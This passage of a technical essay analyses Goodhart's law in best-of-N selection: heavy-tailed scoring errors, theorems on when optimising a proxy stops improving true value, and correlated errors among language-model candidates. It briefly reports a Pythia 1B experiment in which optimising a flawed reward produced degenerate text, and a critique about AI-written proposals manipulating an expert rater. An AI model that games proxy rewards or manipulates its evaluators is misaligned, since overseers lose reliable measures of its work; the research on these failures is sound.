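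In their comparison of right and wrong answers, right answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had a larger variance. A mixture of groups with different spreads can have what looks like a heavy tail over the range that matters, even if each group is normal. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) notes that the component with the largest variance typically dominates the upper tail of a mixture of normals.

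Suppose 90% of candidates have errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the other 10% have errors with a standard deviation of 3. The overall standard deviation is 1.34, so the normal formula predicts an overestimate of 4.3 for 1,000 candidates. The true overestimate is about 7.5, almost entirely because of the 100 or so noisy candidates. For very large N, the overestimate still grows only in proportion to √(ln N), but anyone who calculates σ from the whole pool will underestimate it at every practical N.

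The tail of a reward model's scores also depends on the scale the developer uses to report them. Zhang and colleagues created heavy tails for part of their experiments with a power transformation that keeps all scores in the same order. Such a transformation can't change which answer best-of-N selects, but it can greatly change how far ahead of the rest that answer appears to be. A Hill estimate from raw reward scores is therefore weak evidence about how good the selected answer will be. It is more useful for a metric with fixed units, such as dollars per visitor.

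### Repeated scientific measurements

Scientific measurements provide better data on errors, because laboratories often measure the same quantity several times and report each result's uncertainty. Bailey (2017), in *Not Normal*, collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, nuclear physics, particle physics and comparisons between laboratories. For each pair of measurements of the same quantity, he divided the difference by the pair's combined reported uncertainty. If errors were normally distributed and researchers judged their uncertainties correctly, about 1 pair in 1.7 million would differ by more than five times their combined uncertainty.

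| Field | Pairs more than 5 units apart | Pairs more than 10 units apart | Estimated tail index of one measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between laboratories | 12% | 4.2% | 1.5 |
| Nuclear physics | 3.3% | 0.9% | 1.8 |
| Particle physics | 2.4% | 0.4% | 2.4 |
| Medicine | 2.0% | 0.3% | 2.8 |
| Expected from normal errors | 0.00006% | practically none | none |

Student's t-distribution, a bell-shaped curve with power-law tails, fits the disagreements much better than a normal distribution does. Ten times as many candidates would multiply the overestimate by about 2.3 if a metric had errors like those in medicine, and by about 4.6 if it had errors like those in the laboratory comparisons.

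Bailey rejects several innocent explanations for the heavy tails. If researchers only understated their uncertainty, the errors would still follow a bell curve, only a wider one. Selective publication of striking results could not produce heavy tails either, because if errors were normal, a journal would have to reject millions of studies to publish one false five-unit result. Old, crude work is not the cause, since the laboratory comparisons have the heaviest tails and 93% of them were less than 16 years old.

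His own explanation is that researchers look for mistakes by repeating a measurement under different conditions and checking whether the results disagree by more than expected. These checks are more likely to reveal large errors than small ones, so fewer large errors get published. In his model, the tail index of the remaining errors rises by about one with each additional independent check. The indices are low because repeated measurements usually share equipment, methods or people, so truly independent checks are rare. The six national laboratories with the most experience, which compare their results regularly, reached an index of about 10 on physical standards such as length and mass, but only about 2 on chemical analyses.

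These figures don't carry over directly to a pool of AI-generated candidates. Bailey compared results from different laboratories, while a developer usually scores all candidates with one metric, and an error that affects every candidate equally doesn't change the winner. Earlier studies of repeated measurements with the same instrument found lighter tails, with indices of roughly 3 to 9. These tails still follow power laws, however, and the scientists in Bailey's data had more reason to check each result than a firm has to check each of a million web pages.

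### Where huge errors come from in business metrics

Some of the largest errors are plain mistakes. In one of Bailey's laboratory comparisons, participants measured the radioactivity of a water sample whose true value was about 31 becquerels per kilogram. One laboratory reported 139,352, with an uncertainty of less than 1. A rule that selected the highest reading would have chosen that result no matter how many careful laboratories took part.

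Bailey points out that digital errors naturally include very large ones. A fault that flips one random bit in a stored number is as likely to change the number by 1,024 as by 1. He also cites research finding that the frequency of software errors typically follows a power law with an index between 2 and 3.

Logging faults at a web firm can cause similar errors. Suppose the firm ranks 1,000 equally good pages by revenue per visitor, with 500 visitors each, a purchase rate of 5% and an order value of $50. The true figure is $2.50 per visitor, with a standard error of about $0.49, so the top-ranked page should show about $4.10 by chance. If a logging fault records a single order in cents as if it were in dollars, that order becomes $5,000 and raises the page's revenue per visitor to $12.40, which is 20 standard errors above the true figure.

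Automated traffic can cause a very large error in a simple purchase rate. If 25 of a page's 500 visits come from a script that always completes a test purchase, the measured rate rises from 5% to nearly 10%, almost five standard deviations above the truth. The luckiest of 1,000 normal pages would have a measured rate of 8.4%, so the page with the script would be selected. Purchase rates can't exceed 100%, but that limit is 97 standard deviations away, too far to prevent such errors in practice.

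El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, suggest that feedback loops between a recommendation algorithm and its users might also produce heavy-tailed differences between the algorithm's performance in testing and in use. They support this hypothesis with a simplified simulation rather than data from a platform.

Not every extreme score is an error. Kwa and colleagues note that financial returns have heavy tails, and that a trading program that ignores huge gains and losses has the wrong goal. Ignoring a real $5,000 order from a page would be a similar mistake, although one order is weak evidence of what the page will earn next month.

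### What a small sample cannot show

All of these tests are limited because a sample much smaller than N is unlikely to contain the errors that determine which of N candidates is selected. Suppose the metric makes a gross error on one candidate in 100,000. A test on 16,000 candidates, the size of Kwa and colleagues' Llama sample, has an 85% chance of including no such candidates. A pool of a million will include about ten, and one of them will probably be selected.

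If n randomly chosen candidates include no gross errors, one can be 95% confident that the rate of such errors is below about 3/n. For n = 16,000 this is about one in 5,300, which still allows nearly 190 gross errors in a pool of a million. Lowering the limit to one in a million with the same confidence would take a test of about three million candidates, more than the pool itself.

The web firm has the same problem on a smaller scale. If its logging fault affects one order in 25,000, a pilot with ten pages and 250 orders has a 99% chance of including no faulty orders, in which case the ten scores will look normal. A full run of 1,000 pages, with 25,000 orders, has a 63% chance of including at least one faulty order, which will almost certainly determine which page wins.

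A probability plot or a Hill estimate can't by itself show how often errors larger than those in the sample occur. A Hill estimate from the 100 largest of 16,000 scores (k = 100) describes values that occur between once in 160 candidates and once in 16,000. Using it for a contest among a million candidates assumes that the same law continues beyond the data. However, a ceiling may keep the largest values below what the estimate predicts, or a rare fault that never appeared in the sample may push them above it.

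*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) makes the extrapolation openly. It studies the highest probability, over n queries, that a language model produces a particular behavior, and assumes that the extremes of a transformed version of these probabilities follow the Gumbel shape. It supports this assumption by analogy with the way training loss falls as developers add computing power, and by noting that the extreme-value theorem covers many distributions. The theorem makes the assumption a sensible starting point but doesn't establish how large n must be before the limiting shape applies. According to *Sample, Don't Search*, the Gumbel approximation fits the largest reward closely from about 32 samples when the rewards are a mixture of normal distributions. If a rare fault produces the extremes, the approximation has no data on them until the sample is large enough to contain the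 fault.

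## What happens to the true value of the chosen candidate

As the pool of candidates grows, the chosen candidate's true value can keep rising, level off, fall back to the pool's average or drop below it. It can drop below the average only if the errors are related to true value. If they aren't, the outcome depends mainly on whether errors or true values have the heavier tail.

### The true value to expect behind a score

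E[V | U = u] is the average true value of candidates that score exactly u. The winner's expected true value is the average of this quantity over the distribution of the top score. Adding candidates shifts that distribution toward higher scores, so a larger pool helps as long as E[V | U = u] keeps rising there. If scores and true values are both measured from their pool averages, E[V | U = u] is the expected gain in true value over the average candidate.

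With independent normal errors and normal true values, the curve is the straight line derived earlier, with slope s²/(s² + σ²). In the trials Neyman (2023) describes in *How much do you believe your results*, intervention quality and noise have the same spread, so the slope is 0.5.

The curve never falls for any independent error with a log-concave density, meaning one whose logarithm is straight or bends downward everywhere. Normal, uniform and exponential errors all qualify. A poor candidate needs a larger error than a good one to reach the same score u. When u rises by one point, both need one more point of error, and log-concavity means that the density at the larger error falls by at least as large a proportion as the density at the smaller one. The odds therefore never move toward the poor candidate as the score rises. This holds for every such pair, whatever the distribution of true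 values.

When errors are log-concave, adding candidates never lowers the expected true value of the chosen one. A new candidate replaces the current winner only if it scores higher, and expected true value never falls as the score rises.

Cunningham (2024), in *Too Much Good News is Bad News*, gives a test that needs only the scores. If true values are normal and the errors are independent of them, then

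E[V | U = u] = −s² · d/du ln f(u),

where f is the density of the scores. The curve falls exactly where ln f bends upward. On a histogram with a logarithmic vertical axis, this is a right-hand side that gets flatter as scores rise. The test is hard to apply at the far right, where a sample has few scores.

### When a higher score becomes bad news

If errors are heavy-tailed and true values have a lighter tail, the curve rises, peaks and then declines toward the pool's average. Cunningham gives the example of an A/B test with a margin of error of one percentage point, where a measured effect of +2% is persuasive but +50% probably means that someone misconfigured the experiment. The idea goes back at least to a 1961 paper by the statistician Bruno de Finetti, which showed that people who expect heavy-tailed noise should discount outliers.

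Cunningham's formula also gives the speed of the decline. If the errors have a power-law tail with index α, the density of very high scores shrinks like u^(−(α+1)), and the formula becomes

E[V | U = u] ≈ s²(α + 1)/u.

With s = 1 and α = 3, a score of 10 implies a true gain of about 0.4, and a score of 100 implies about 0.04. Since the top score grows like N^(1/α), the true gain in this range shrinks like N^(−1/α). Generating a thousand times as many candidates would therefore cut the true gain by a factor of ten.

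### Where the curve ends

Kwa and colleagues proved two theorems about very strong selection. They consider all candidates that score at least t, and find the limit of their average true value as t rises. Their Theorem 5 has four conditions:

- X and V are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, so that P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) → 2 as x → ∞ for two independent errors X₁ and X₂.
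- For some p > 1, t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) → 0 as t → ∞.

Under these conditions, the average true value of candidates that score at least t tends to E[V], the average of the whole pool.

The subexponential condition is slightly stricter than having a heavy tail. When errors satisfy it, the sum of two errors is huge about twice as often as one error is, because a huge sum usually comes from a single extreme value. Power laws, lognormal distributions and stretched exponentials satisfy the condition.

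The last condition requires true values to have a lighter tail than errors by more than a factor of t. For power laws, this means the tail index of true values must exceed that of errors by more than 1. If the gap g between the indices is between 0 and 1, the share of candidates with a very high score t that owe it to a huge true value shrinks like t^(−g). But each of them has a true value of about t, so together they add about t^(1−g) to the average, which grows with t. With indices of 3.5 for true values and 3 for errors, for example, the winner of a very large pool is usually an ordinary candidate with a huge error, but the average true gain still grows without limit because a few winners have huge true values.

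The proof of Theorem 5 compares each candidate's chance of passing the threshold with that of a candidate whose true value is zero. A candidate with true value v needs an error above t − v, so the ratio of the two chances is

Q(v) = P(X > t − v) / P(X > t).

If Q(v) were 1 for every v, the candidates that passed would have the same true values as the pool. The proof cuts the range of v at −h, h and t − h, where h grows with t but much more slowly, and shows that no region shifts the average in the limit:

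1. Below −h, true values are so rare that they contribute almost nothing.
2. Between −h and h, which covers nearly all candidates, the error's tail is so flat that Q(v) is close to 1.
3. Between h and t − h, a candidate needs both a fairly high true value and a fairly large error, and this combination is much rarer than one huge error.
4. Above t − h, a candidate needs little or no help from its error, and Q(v) can be enormous. The last condition of the theorem makes such true values too rare to matter.

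Selection stops working mainly because the error distribution has a flat tail in the second region. If errors follow a power law with α = 3, an extra point of true value raises a candidate's chance of passing a threshold of 100 by 3%, and of passing 1,000 by 0.3%. If errors are instead normal with σ = 1, an extra point multiplies the chance of passing a threshold of 10 by about 15,000.

Theorem 6 covers errors of the second kind, for which P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) → 0. If X and V are independent, and V has a finite mean and no upper limit, the average true value of candidates that score at least t grows without limit. The proof picks any level c and compares the candidates below c with those above c + 1:

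P(V < c | U ≥ t) / P(V > c + 1 | U ≥ t) ≤ [P(X > t − c) / P(X > t − c − 1)] · [P(V < c) / P(V > c + 1)].

The first factor on the right goes to zero as t rises, and the second does not depend on t. So for any c, nearly all the candidates that pass have true values of at least c once t is high enough.

Both theorems also apply to best-of-N, which keeps only the top-scoring candidate instead of every candidate above a threshold. If the second-highest score in the pool is t, the winner's expected true value is the average true value of all possible candidates that score above t. As N grows, t passes any fixed level, so the winner's expected true value has the same limit as under threshold selection.

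Kwa and colleagues also simulated pools of 1 to 65,536 candidates. True values had a standard deviation of 2 and errors a standard deviation of 1, so most of the variation in scores came from differences in true value. With normal errors, the winner's true value kept rising as the pool grew. They then combined two distributions of true values with three heavy-tailed distributions of errors, and the winner's true value eventually declined in all six combinations. The peak came at around 100 or 1,000 candidates in five of them and near the largest pools in the sixth. With errors from a Lévy distribution, whose tail index is 0.5, the winner was never much better than average. They ran only 100 trials at each pool size, so each average is uncertain by up to about 0.2 and the positions of the peaks are approximate.

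### Between the two theorems

Exponential errors satisfy neither theorem, because P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) is the same for every t. El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out a case in which true values lie evenly between 0 and 1 and the average error is 1/λ. Once t is above 1, every candidate needs a positive error to pass, and its chance of getting one that is large enough is

e^(−λ(t − v)) = e^(−λt) · e^(λv).

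The threshold appears only in the factor e^(−λt), which is the same for all candidates. Raising it removes good and bad candidates in the same proportion, and the average true value of those that pass stays at

1/(1 − e^(−λ)) − 1/λ.

The average true value of the whole pool is 0.5. As the number of candidates grows, the average true value of the chosen candidate levels off at 0.90 if the average error is 0.1, and at 0.58 if the average error is 1. With an average error of 0.1, about one candidate in ten scores above 1, so scoring more than a few dozen candidates gains almost nothing.

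The curve also levels off, at λs², when true values are normal and have no upper limit. If s = 1 and the errors are exponential with a standard deviation of 1, the expected true gain never exceeds 1, however many candidates the chooser scores. With normal errors of the same size, ten candidates give an expected gain of 1.1.

Theorem 6 describes only the far end of the curve, and light-tailed errors can still produce a dip before that. Suppose true values are normal with s = 1, and errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1 for 90% of candidates and 3 for the other 10%. The expected true value rises to 1.25 at a score of 3.3, because most candidates with such scores belong to the accurately scored group. It then falls to 0.63 at a score of 5.9, where nearly all candidates belong to the noisy group. It returns to 1.25 only at a score of 12.5, which about one candidate in 250,000 reaches.

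A heavy tail can be just as slow to show its final effect. For true values between 0 and 1 and lognormal errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang found by numerical computation that the average true value of top scorers rises, falls and rises again. They warn that the computation may be unreliable and that the pattern may not hold for smaller errors. By Theorem 5, the average must eventually fall back to 0.5 after the second rise. But with their error standard deviation of about 0.25, the expected true value is still about 0.77 at scores that fewer than one candidate in 10^20 would reach.

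### A rare fault

Rare faults can bring the true gain down at pool sizes that developers do reach. Suppose true values and ordinary errors are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, but one candidate in 10,000 also has a fault that adds a huge amount to its score. The fault has nothing to do with the candidate's true value, and fault sizes vary far more than ordinary scores do. If a pool contains no fault, the winner's expected true gain is κ(N)/√2. If it contains any, the candidate with the largest fault wins, and its expected true gain is about zero. The chance of no fault is 0.9999^N, so

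true gain ≈ 0.9999^N · κ(N)/√2.

| N | Chance of at least one fault | True gain | True gain without faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | about 0 | 3.1 |

The true gain peaks at a little under 1,000 candidates, about a tenth of the pool size at which one fault is expected. At 10,000 candidates the mean true gain is 1.0, but the winner is about 2.7 better than average in 37% of pools and no better than a random pick in the other 63%.

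The collapse in true value depends on how much the fault sizes vary. If every fault added the same amount to the score, ordinary scores would determine the ranking among the faulty candidates. A pool of a million would contain about 100 of them, and the highest-scoring one would have an expected true gain of about 1.8.

If fault sizes follow the positive half of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1,000, the errors are light-tailed, so by Theorem 6 the true gain must eventually recover. But it returns to 1 only when the top score is about a million, and the number of candidates needed to produce such a score has more than 200,000 digits.

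### Why independent errors cannot make the winner worse than average

Independent errors can cancel the whole gain from selection, but they cannot push the winner's expected true value below the pool's average. For any fixed error x, a candidate passes the threshold t if its true value V is at least t − x, and the average of V above any cutoff is at least its overall average. This holds for every x, so it also holds on average over all errors. The word "catastrophic" in catastrophic Goodhart therefore refers to losing the gain from selection.

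El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a "strong" Goodhart's law, in which harder selection harms the goal, even with independent errors. This is compatible with the result above because the two use different comparisons. El-Mhamdi and Hoang measure the correlation between score and true value among the top-scoring candidates, and call Goodhart's law weak if it is close to zero and strong if it is negative. A negative correlation shows that true value tends to fall as the score rises, but the average true value can still be above the pool's average. In their main example, true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors follow a power law. The average true value of top scorers rises, drops sharply and settles at 0.5, the average without selection, so harder selection can be harmful compared with stopping earlier.

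The correlation is negative because the average overshoot of a power-law error grows with the threshold it must exceed. An error with tail index α that exceeds x does so by x/(α − 1) on average. If α = 3 and candidates need a score of at least 10 to pass, a candidate with a true value of 0 needs an error of at least 10, and its score averages 15 when it passes. A candidate with a true value of 1 needs an error of at least 9, and its score averages 14.5 when it passes. Among candidates that pass, the worse one therefore tends to score higher. For exponential errors, the average overshoot is the same for any x, so the correlation is zero on the plateau.

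El-Mhamdi and Hoang conclude that if true values and errors both follow power laws, the correlation turns negative whenever the errors have the heavier tail. Their formula supports this only when the two tail indices differ by more than 1, because a constant they assume to be positive is negative for smaller gaps. With that correction, the boundary is the same as in Theorem 5.

They also suggest a rule of thumb of keeping at least a fraction σ/s of the candidates. When score and true value have a correlation of 0.99, σ/s is about 0.14, so the rule means keeping at least the top 14%, which corresponds to picking the best of about seven. The rule fits their example with bounded true values but is far too strict for others. In one of their examples with power-law true values, σ/s is 1/256, but the harm begins only when the chooser keeps about one candidate in 4 million.

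### When true values have the heavier tail

Large pools help when true values have a heavier tail than errors. Theorem 5 also applies with the roles of V and X swapped, so the average error of very high scorers tends to the average error of the pool, which is zero for an unbiased metric. Suppose true values follow the power law P(V > v) = v^(−3) and errors are normal with σ = 1. Cunningham's formula, with the same swap, gives an expected overestimate of about 4/u for a high score u. Going from 1,000 candidates to a million raises the winner's typical score from 13.5 to 135 and reduces the expected overestimate from about 0.3 to about 0.03, so the winner's true value rises about tenfold.

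A commenter on *How much do you believe your results* objects to Neyman's example, which gives quality and noise the same spread. The commenter argues that if the best intervention is ten standard deviations better than the mean, normally distributed errors barely affect the estimate of its quality. They also expect experimental noise to be normal, because a trial averages over many people. This is a good argument about sampling noise, but Cunningham points out that mistakes in running an experiment are another source of error, with even fatter tails than the effects that experiments measure.

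If true values and errors have the same heavy-tailed distribution, a winner's expected true value is half its score, as it is for two equal normal distributions. With heavy tails, however, a huge score comes almost entirely from true value or almost entirely from error, with even odds, as Kwa and Thomas (2023) explain in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, the blog post that preceded the paper by Kwa and colleagues. They add that a modest difference in spread can determine which source dominates. For tails that shrink like e^(−√x), the expected true gain disappears in the limit if the errors are twice as spread out as the true values. For power laws with α = 3 and the same difference in spread, one in nine huge scores would still come from true value, and the expected true gain would keep growing.

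### Errors that depend on true value

It is reasonable to assume that some scoring errors are independent of a candidate's true value, such as those from a logging fault that affects good and bad web pages alike. The assumption is poor for errors from something like a fake countdown clock, which raises a page's score but lowers its true value, so the error is larger on worse pages.

Kwa and colleagues give an example showing that Theorem 6 fails without independence. True values are normal with s = 1. Candidates with true values between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and the metric scores all the others exactly. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every true value, but very high scores still come almost entirely from the middle group, because a large error is much more common than an equally large true value.

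Kwa and colleagues state that the winner's expected true value tends to 0, which would leave no gain. The limit is 1, the upper edge of the noisy group, because a higher true value still helps a candidate within that group. Their main point still holds, because the gain is bounded even though true values are not. For a pool of a million candidates, the gain is about 0.5, compared with 2.2 if every candidate had an independent error with a standard deviation of 2.

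A small change to the example erases the gain. If the noisy candidates are those with true values between −1 and 0, the winner's true value approaches 0 as the number of candidates grows. If they are those with true values between −2 and −1, it approaches −1, so selecting harder on an unbiased, light-tailed metric eventually produces a winner worse than a random pick.

Kwa and Thomas pose an exercise in which the true value of the chosen candidate can fall without limit. In one solution, true values follow a two-sided exponential distribution, and the metric is exact for candidates with a true value of zero or more. For a candidate with a negative true value v, the metric adds or subtracts v² − v with equal probability, so the error averages zero. If the metric adds it, the score is v², so a candidate with a true value of −10 scores 100. About one candidate in 88,000 has a negative true value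 and scores at least 100, while fewer than one in 10^43 has a true value of at least 100. The average true value of candidates that score at least 100 is about −11.

Stricter selection can lower the true value of the chosen candidates even when the error has the same mean and variance at every true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error always has mean zero and the same variance, but its tail is slightly heavier for worse candidates. As selection gets stricter, the average true value of the top scorers falls without limit. Checking only the mean and variance of the errors would not reveal the problem.

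Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, present a case in which true value falls to its minimum. True values follow an exponential distribution with a minimum of 0 and a mean of 1. Given a true value v, the chance that the error exceeds x is

P(X > x | V = v) = e^(−v(x^α − 1)), for x of at least 1.

Candidates with lower true values tend to have larger errors. Over the whole pool, the errors follow a power law with index α, and the average true value of candidates that score at least t shrinks like t^(−α) as t increases.

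Majka and El-Mhamdi emphasize that a lighter tail makes true value fall faster, the reverse of the usual pattern, but their comparison holds the score fixed. In a pool of N candidates, with N fixed, the tail index α makes almost no difference once errors decide the winner, because changing α stretches or squeezes the errors without changing their order. The winner's expected true value is then about 2/N for any α. With α = 2 and 10,000 candidates, that is 0.0002, compared with a pool average of 1.

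Majka and El-Mhamdi also define "strong" differently. They call Goodhart's law strong only when true value falls to its minimum, and weak when true value stays below its maximum. The return to the pool's average under independent errors is therefore weak by their definition.

They find dependence much less harmful when true values and errors are jointly normal with covariance c. The average true value of candidates that score above a high threshold t is then approximately

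t · (s² + c) / (s² + σ² + 2c).

They assume that s is larger than σ, which guarantees a positive slope. Otherwise the slope can be negative. With s = 1, σ = 2 and a correlation of −0.75 between true value and error, c is −1.5 and the slope is −0.25, so each extra point of score predicts a quarter of a point less true value. Such a metric correlates negatively with true value across the whole pool, so anyone who checked the true values of a modest random sample would probably notice. The unbiased examples above are harder to detect because their scores correlate positively with true value across the whole pool.

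Kwa and colleagues produced this kind of failure in a language model. They trained Pythia 1B to maximize the sum of a reward model's score, which stood in for true value, and a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more often than normal. Later, "the" replaced much of the other text, and the measured reward passed a billion. Such text is presumably worse than an average answer, so the error was not independent of true value. The outcome depended on the settings, and they note that capping the reward would have prevented it.

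### How plausible independence is

A reviewer of Kwa and Thomas's post on the forum LessWrong calls their independence assumption implausible, arguing that a proxy usually works in the familiar conditions that led people to choose it and stops working elsewhere. For example, smiling faces are normally a sign of happy people, but not in a world that contains far more lifelike dummies than humans. Kwa and Thomas had applied their model to an expert who rates AI-written research proposals. The reviewer objects that very skillful manipulation in a proposal would break the usual connection between rating and quality, and the resulting error would not behave like independent noise.

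Kwa and Thomas had already conceded part of this. They expect complicated plans to vary more in true value and to be harder to rate, although some very good work, such as a formal proof, may be easier to check. They also acknowledge that some metrics may not split naturally into true value plus error. They add that training a model on a score differs from keeping only its high-scoring outputs, but this matters less for best-of-N, which selects outputs by score.

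Dependence between errors and true value may also explain results that the theorems do not predict. In experiments with reward models, true value has declined under strong selection. Yet the reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured seemed to have light tails, and light-tailed independent errors should not cause a lasting decline. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and true value are related, and that answers with very large errors tend to be bad. They also leave open that a better search might find heavy tails in the models they measured, or that the reward models in the earlier experiments had heavier-tailed errors.

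## How similarity among AI-generated candidates slows the growth

When one language model writes all N candidates, they often share part of their scoring error, so the overestimate of the winner's score grows more slowly with N than it would if the errors were independent. If half the error variance is shared, picking the best of 1,000 equally good candidates inflates the winner's score as much as picking the best of about 56 candidates with independent errors.

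Sampling a model 1,000 times gives separate random draws from the same distribution. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) compares a model's repeated answers to one problem with survey answers from several people in one household. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) attributes this similarity to training. Each person knows a small and unusual part of what humanity knows, so 100 people search 100 different regions, whereas training merges the writing of millions of people into one distribution that every session draws from. Candidates from one model therefore tend to share strengths and faults, including faults that a metric rewards.

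### Shared and individual error

Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two candidates, and suppose it is the same for every pair and not negative. Normal errors then split into two independent parts, a form that *Improving the Power of Bonferroni Adjustments* (2026) uses for testing many hypotheses at once:

X_i = σ√ρ · Z₀ + σ√(1−ρ) · Z_i.

Z₀ is a single standard normal draw that all candidates share, and Z_i is a separate draw for candidate i. The shared part can't change the ranking, so if the candidates are equally good, the one with the largest Z_i wins. Z₀ averages zero over many pools, which leaves

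expected overestimate = √(1−ρ) · σ · κ(N).

*Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution* (Owen and Steck, 1962) shows more generally how to derive the moments of ranked, equally correlated normal variables from the independent case.

The errors within one pool have a spread of √(1−ρ)·σ. An estimate of σ taken from that spread already excludes the error the candidates share, so multiplying it by √(1−ρ) would count the similarity twice.

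Similar candidates can have independent errors. In the web-page example, each page has its own 500 visitors, so the errors are independent even if the 1,000 pages are nearly identical, and the winner still looks about three points better than it is. A holiday week that lifts every page's sales would add a shared error. In Hu and Tang's self-improvement loops, shared error made up 40% to 56% of the error variance in a rewrite's measured gain.

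### The effective number of candidates

The effective number of candidates, N_eff, is the number of independent candidates that would give the same selection effect:

κ(N_eff) = √(1−ρ) · κ(N).

For ρ = 0.5 and N = 1,000, the right-hand side is 0.707 × 3.24 = 2.29, which is approximately κ(56).

| Error correlation ρ | Overestimate, relative to independent errors | N_eff for N = 100 | N_eff for N = 1,000 | N_eff for N = 1 million |
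|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 0.1 | 95% | 70 | 570 | 290,000 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 16 | 56 | 2,000 |
| 0.9 | 32% | 2.8 | 4 | 10 |

At ρ = 0.5 the overestimate falls by only 29%, but the effective number falls by 94% for a thousand candidates and by 99.8% for a million. The reason is that κ(N) is so flat. Since κ(N)² grows roughly like 2 ln N, squaring both sides of the definition gives ln N_eff ≈ (1−ρ) ln N, or

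N_eff ≈ N^(1−ρ).

At ρ = 0.5, this approximation gives an effective number of √N. The exact values are about twice as large, because √(2 ln N) approximates κ(N) poorly at these sizes. A small effective number can still go with a substantial overestimate. For example, the best of 1,000 candidates looks 2.3σ too good when their effective number is 56.

Survey statisticians use a different effective number, N/(1 + (N−1)ρ), which Bay and Yearick apply to repeated answers from a model. It can never exceed 1/ρ, so 1,000 answers with ρ = 0.5 count as about two. This formula applies to averages, where the individual errors cancel and the shared error remains. In selection, the shared error drops out of the comparison and the largest individual error keeps growing with N. Putting two into κ would therefore predict an overestimate of 0.56σ, when the true one is 2.29σ. Bay and Yearick treat estimation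 and selection separately.

The formula for N_eff also assumes that every pair of candidates is equally similar, but real pools often contain near copies. A pool of 1,000 made up of 56 distinct candidates, each appearing about 18 times with the same error, also has an effective number of 56. If more copies of these candidates are added until the pool reaches a million, the effective number stays at 56, whereas it rises to 2,000 in the evenly correlated pool.

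Similarity offers less protection when the individual errors have a heavy tail. If they follow a power law with α = 3, making them all 29% smaller still lowers the overestimate by 29%. Because the overestimate grows like N^(1/3), this has the same effect as removing about 65% of the candidates, whatever the size of the pool.

### A measurement on prompts

The most direct measurement for language models comes from *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection*, a preprint posted in August 2026 that has not been peer reviewed. It studies prompt search, in which a developer tries many wordings of an instruction and keeps the one that scores best on a set of test questions. Its data are four tables recording which questions each prompt got right, covering three tasks (judging the sentiment of film reviews, telling subjective from objective sentences, and sorting news by topic) and two small models,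 Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Resampling the tables with 1 to 100 prompts and 20 to 200 questions showed how far the winning prompt's score exceeded its accuracy. On all three tasks, the resampling reproduced the bias of a real search with the same numbers of prompts and questions.

The preprint estimates the effective number in two ways. The first uses the correlations among the prompts' results, and would give N for unrelated prompts and 1 for identical ones. The second finds the number of independent candidates that would produce the observed selection gap. By both estimates, pools of 105 to 111 prompts are equivalent to about 1.5 to 3.5 independent draws. In the formula above, that would mean an error correlation between 0.86 and 0.98.

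Another of its results does not fit this range of 1.5 to 3.5. On the subjective-or-objective task, the best of 100 prompts, scored on 100 questions, overestimated its accuracy by 8.8 percentage points. A score from 100 randomly drawn right-or-wrong questions has a standard deviation of at most 5 points, so an overestimate that large needs at least 16 independent candidates. The range is reasonable evidence that the prompts were very alike, but a poor basis for predicting the overestimate. The preprint also describes similarity as inflating the bias, but its own results show that similarity reduces it, because a correction that treated all the prompts as independent was far too large.

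AI-written prompts were the least diverse on all three tasks, contrary to the study's hypothesis. Their effective number was 1.7% to 4.1% of the number of prompts, compared with 14% to 24% both for hand-written seed prompts and for paraphrases and mutations. Differences in group size could explain this, because the percentage falls as a group grows even if the prompts are no more alike. At ρ = 0.9, ten candidates have an effective number of 1.8, or 18%, and a hundred have 2.8, or 2.8%. Both percentages lie inside the reported ranges, so the comparison is convincing only if the groups were of similar size.

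### How alike AI-generated ideas and texts are

Other studies measure how similar the candidates' content is. Similar content makes correlated error more likely, but the two are not the same. Many of these studies represent each text's meaning as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compare two texts by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is near 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones.

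Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, compared students' and GPT-4's ideas for new products for college students. The average similarity between two ideas was 0.22 for the students and 0.41 for GPT-4. At least 80% of the gap remained after a language model had reworded all the ideas, so writing style explains little of it. With GPT-4o, the average similarity was 0.32 for ideas drawn from batches of 100 and 0.55 for ideas each generated in a separate session. A model can avoid repeating its earlier ideas if it can see them, but best-of-N normally generates each output separately. Ideas pooled from four companies' models were nearly as diverse as the students' ideas.

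Deng and colleagues sorted ideas for fitness products by industry context, psychological need and product form. Ten ideas from each of 99 people covered 208 combinations of context, need and form, while ten from each of 99 GPT-4o sessions covered 89. The first ideas from newer models may vary even less. Each idea falls into one context, one need and one form, so ten identical ideas would cover three categories. The first ideas from ten GPT-5.6 Sol sessions covered 4.2 on average, compared with 8.7 for ten GPT-4o sessions and 14.3 for ten people.

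How a developer generates the pool can change this greatly. Giving each GPT-4o session a different randomly chosen persona, such as a retired politician, raised the count to 208, the same as for people. After adding an instruction to draft short titles and make them more distinct before writing them out, 83 sessions covered 240 combinations, while 83 people covered 196.

Embeddings can make ideas look more alike than they are. Deng and colleagues found a similarity of 0.71 between a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, mainly because the model described both in terms of sensors and an app. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured an average similarity of about 0.81 among answers that one model gave to the same prompt. But answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas already had a similarity of 0.70 to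 0.72.

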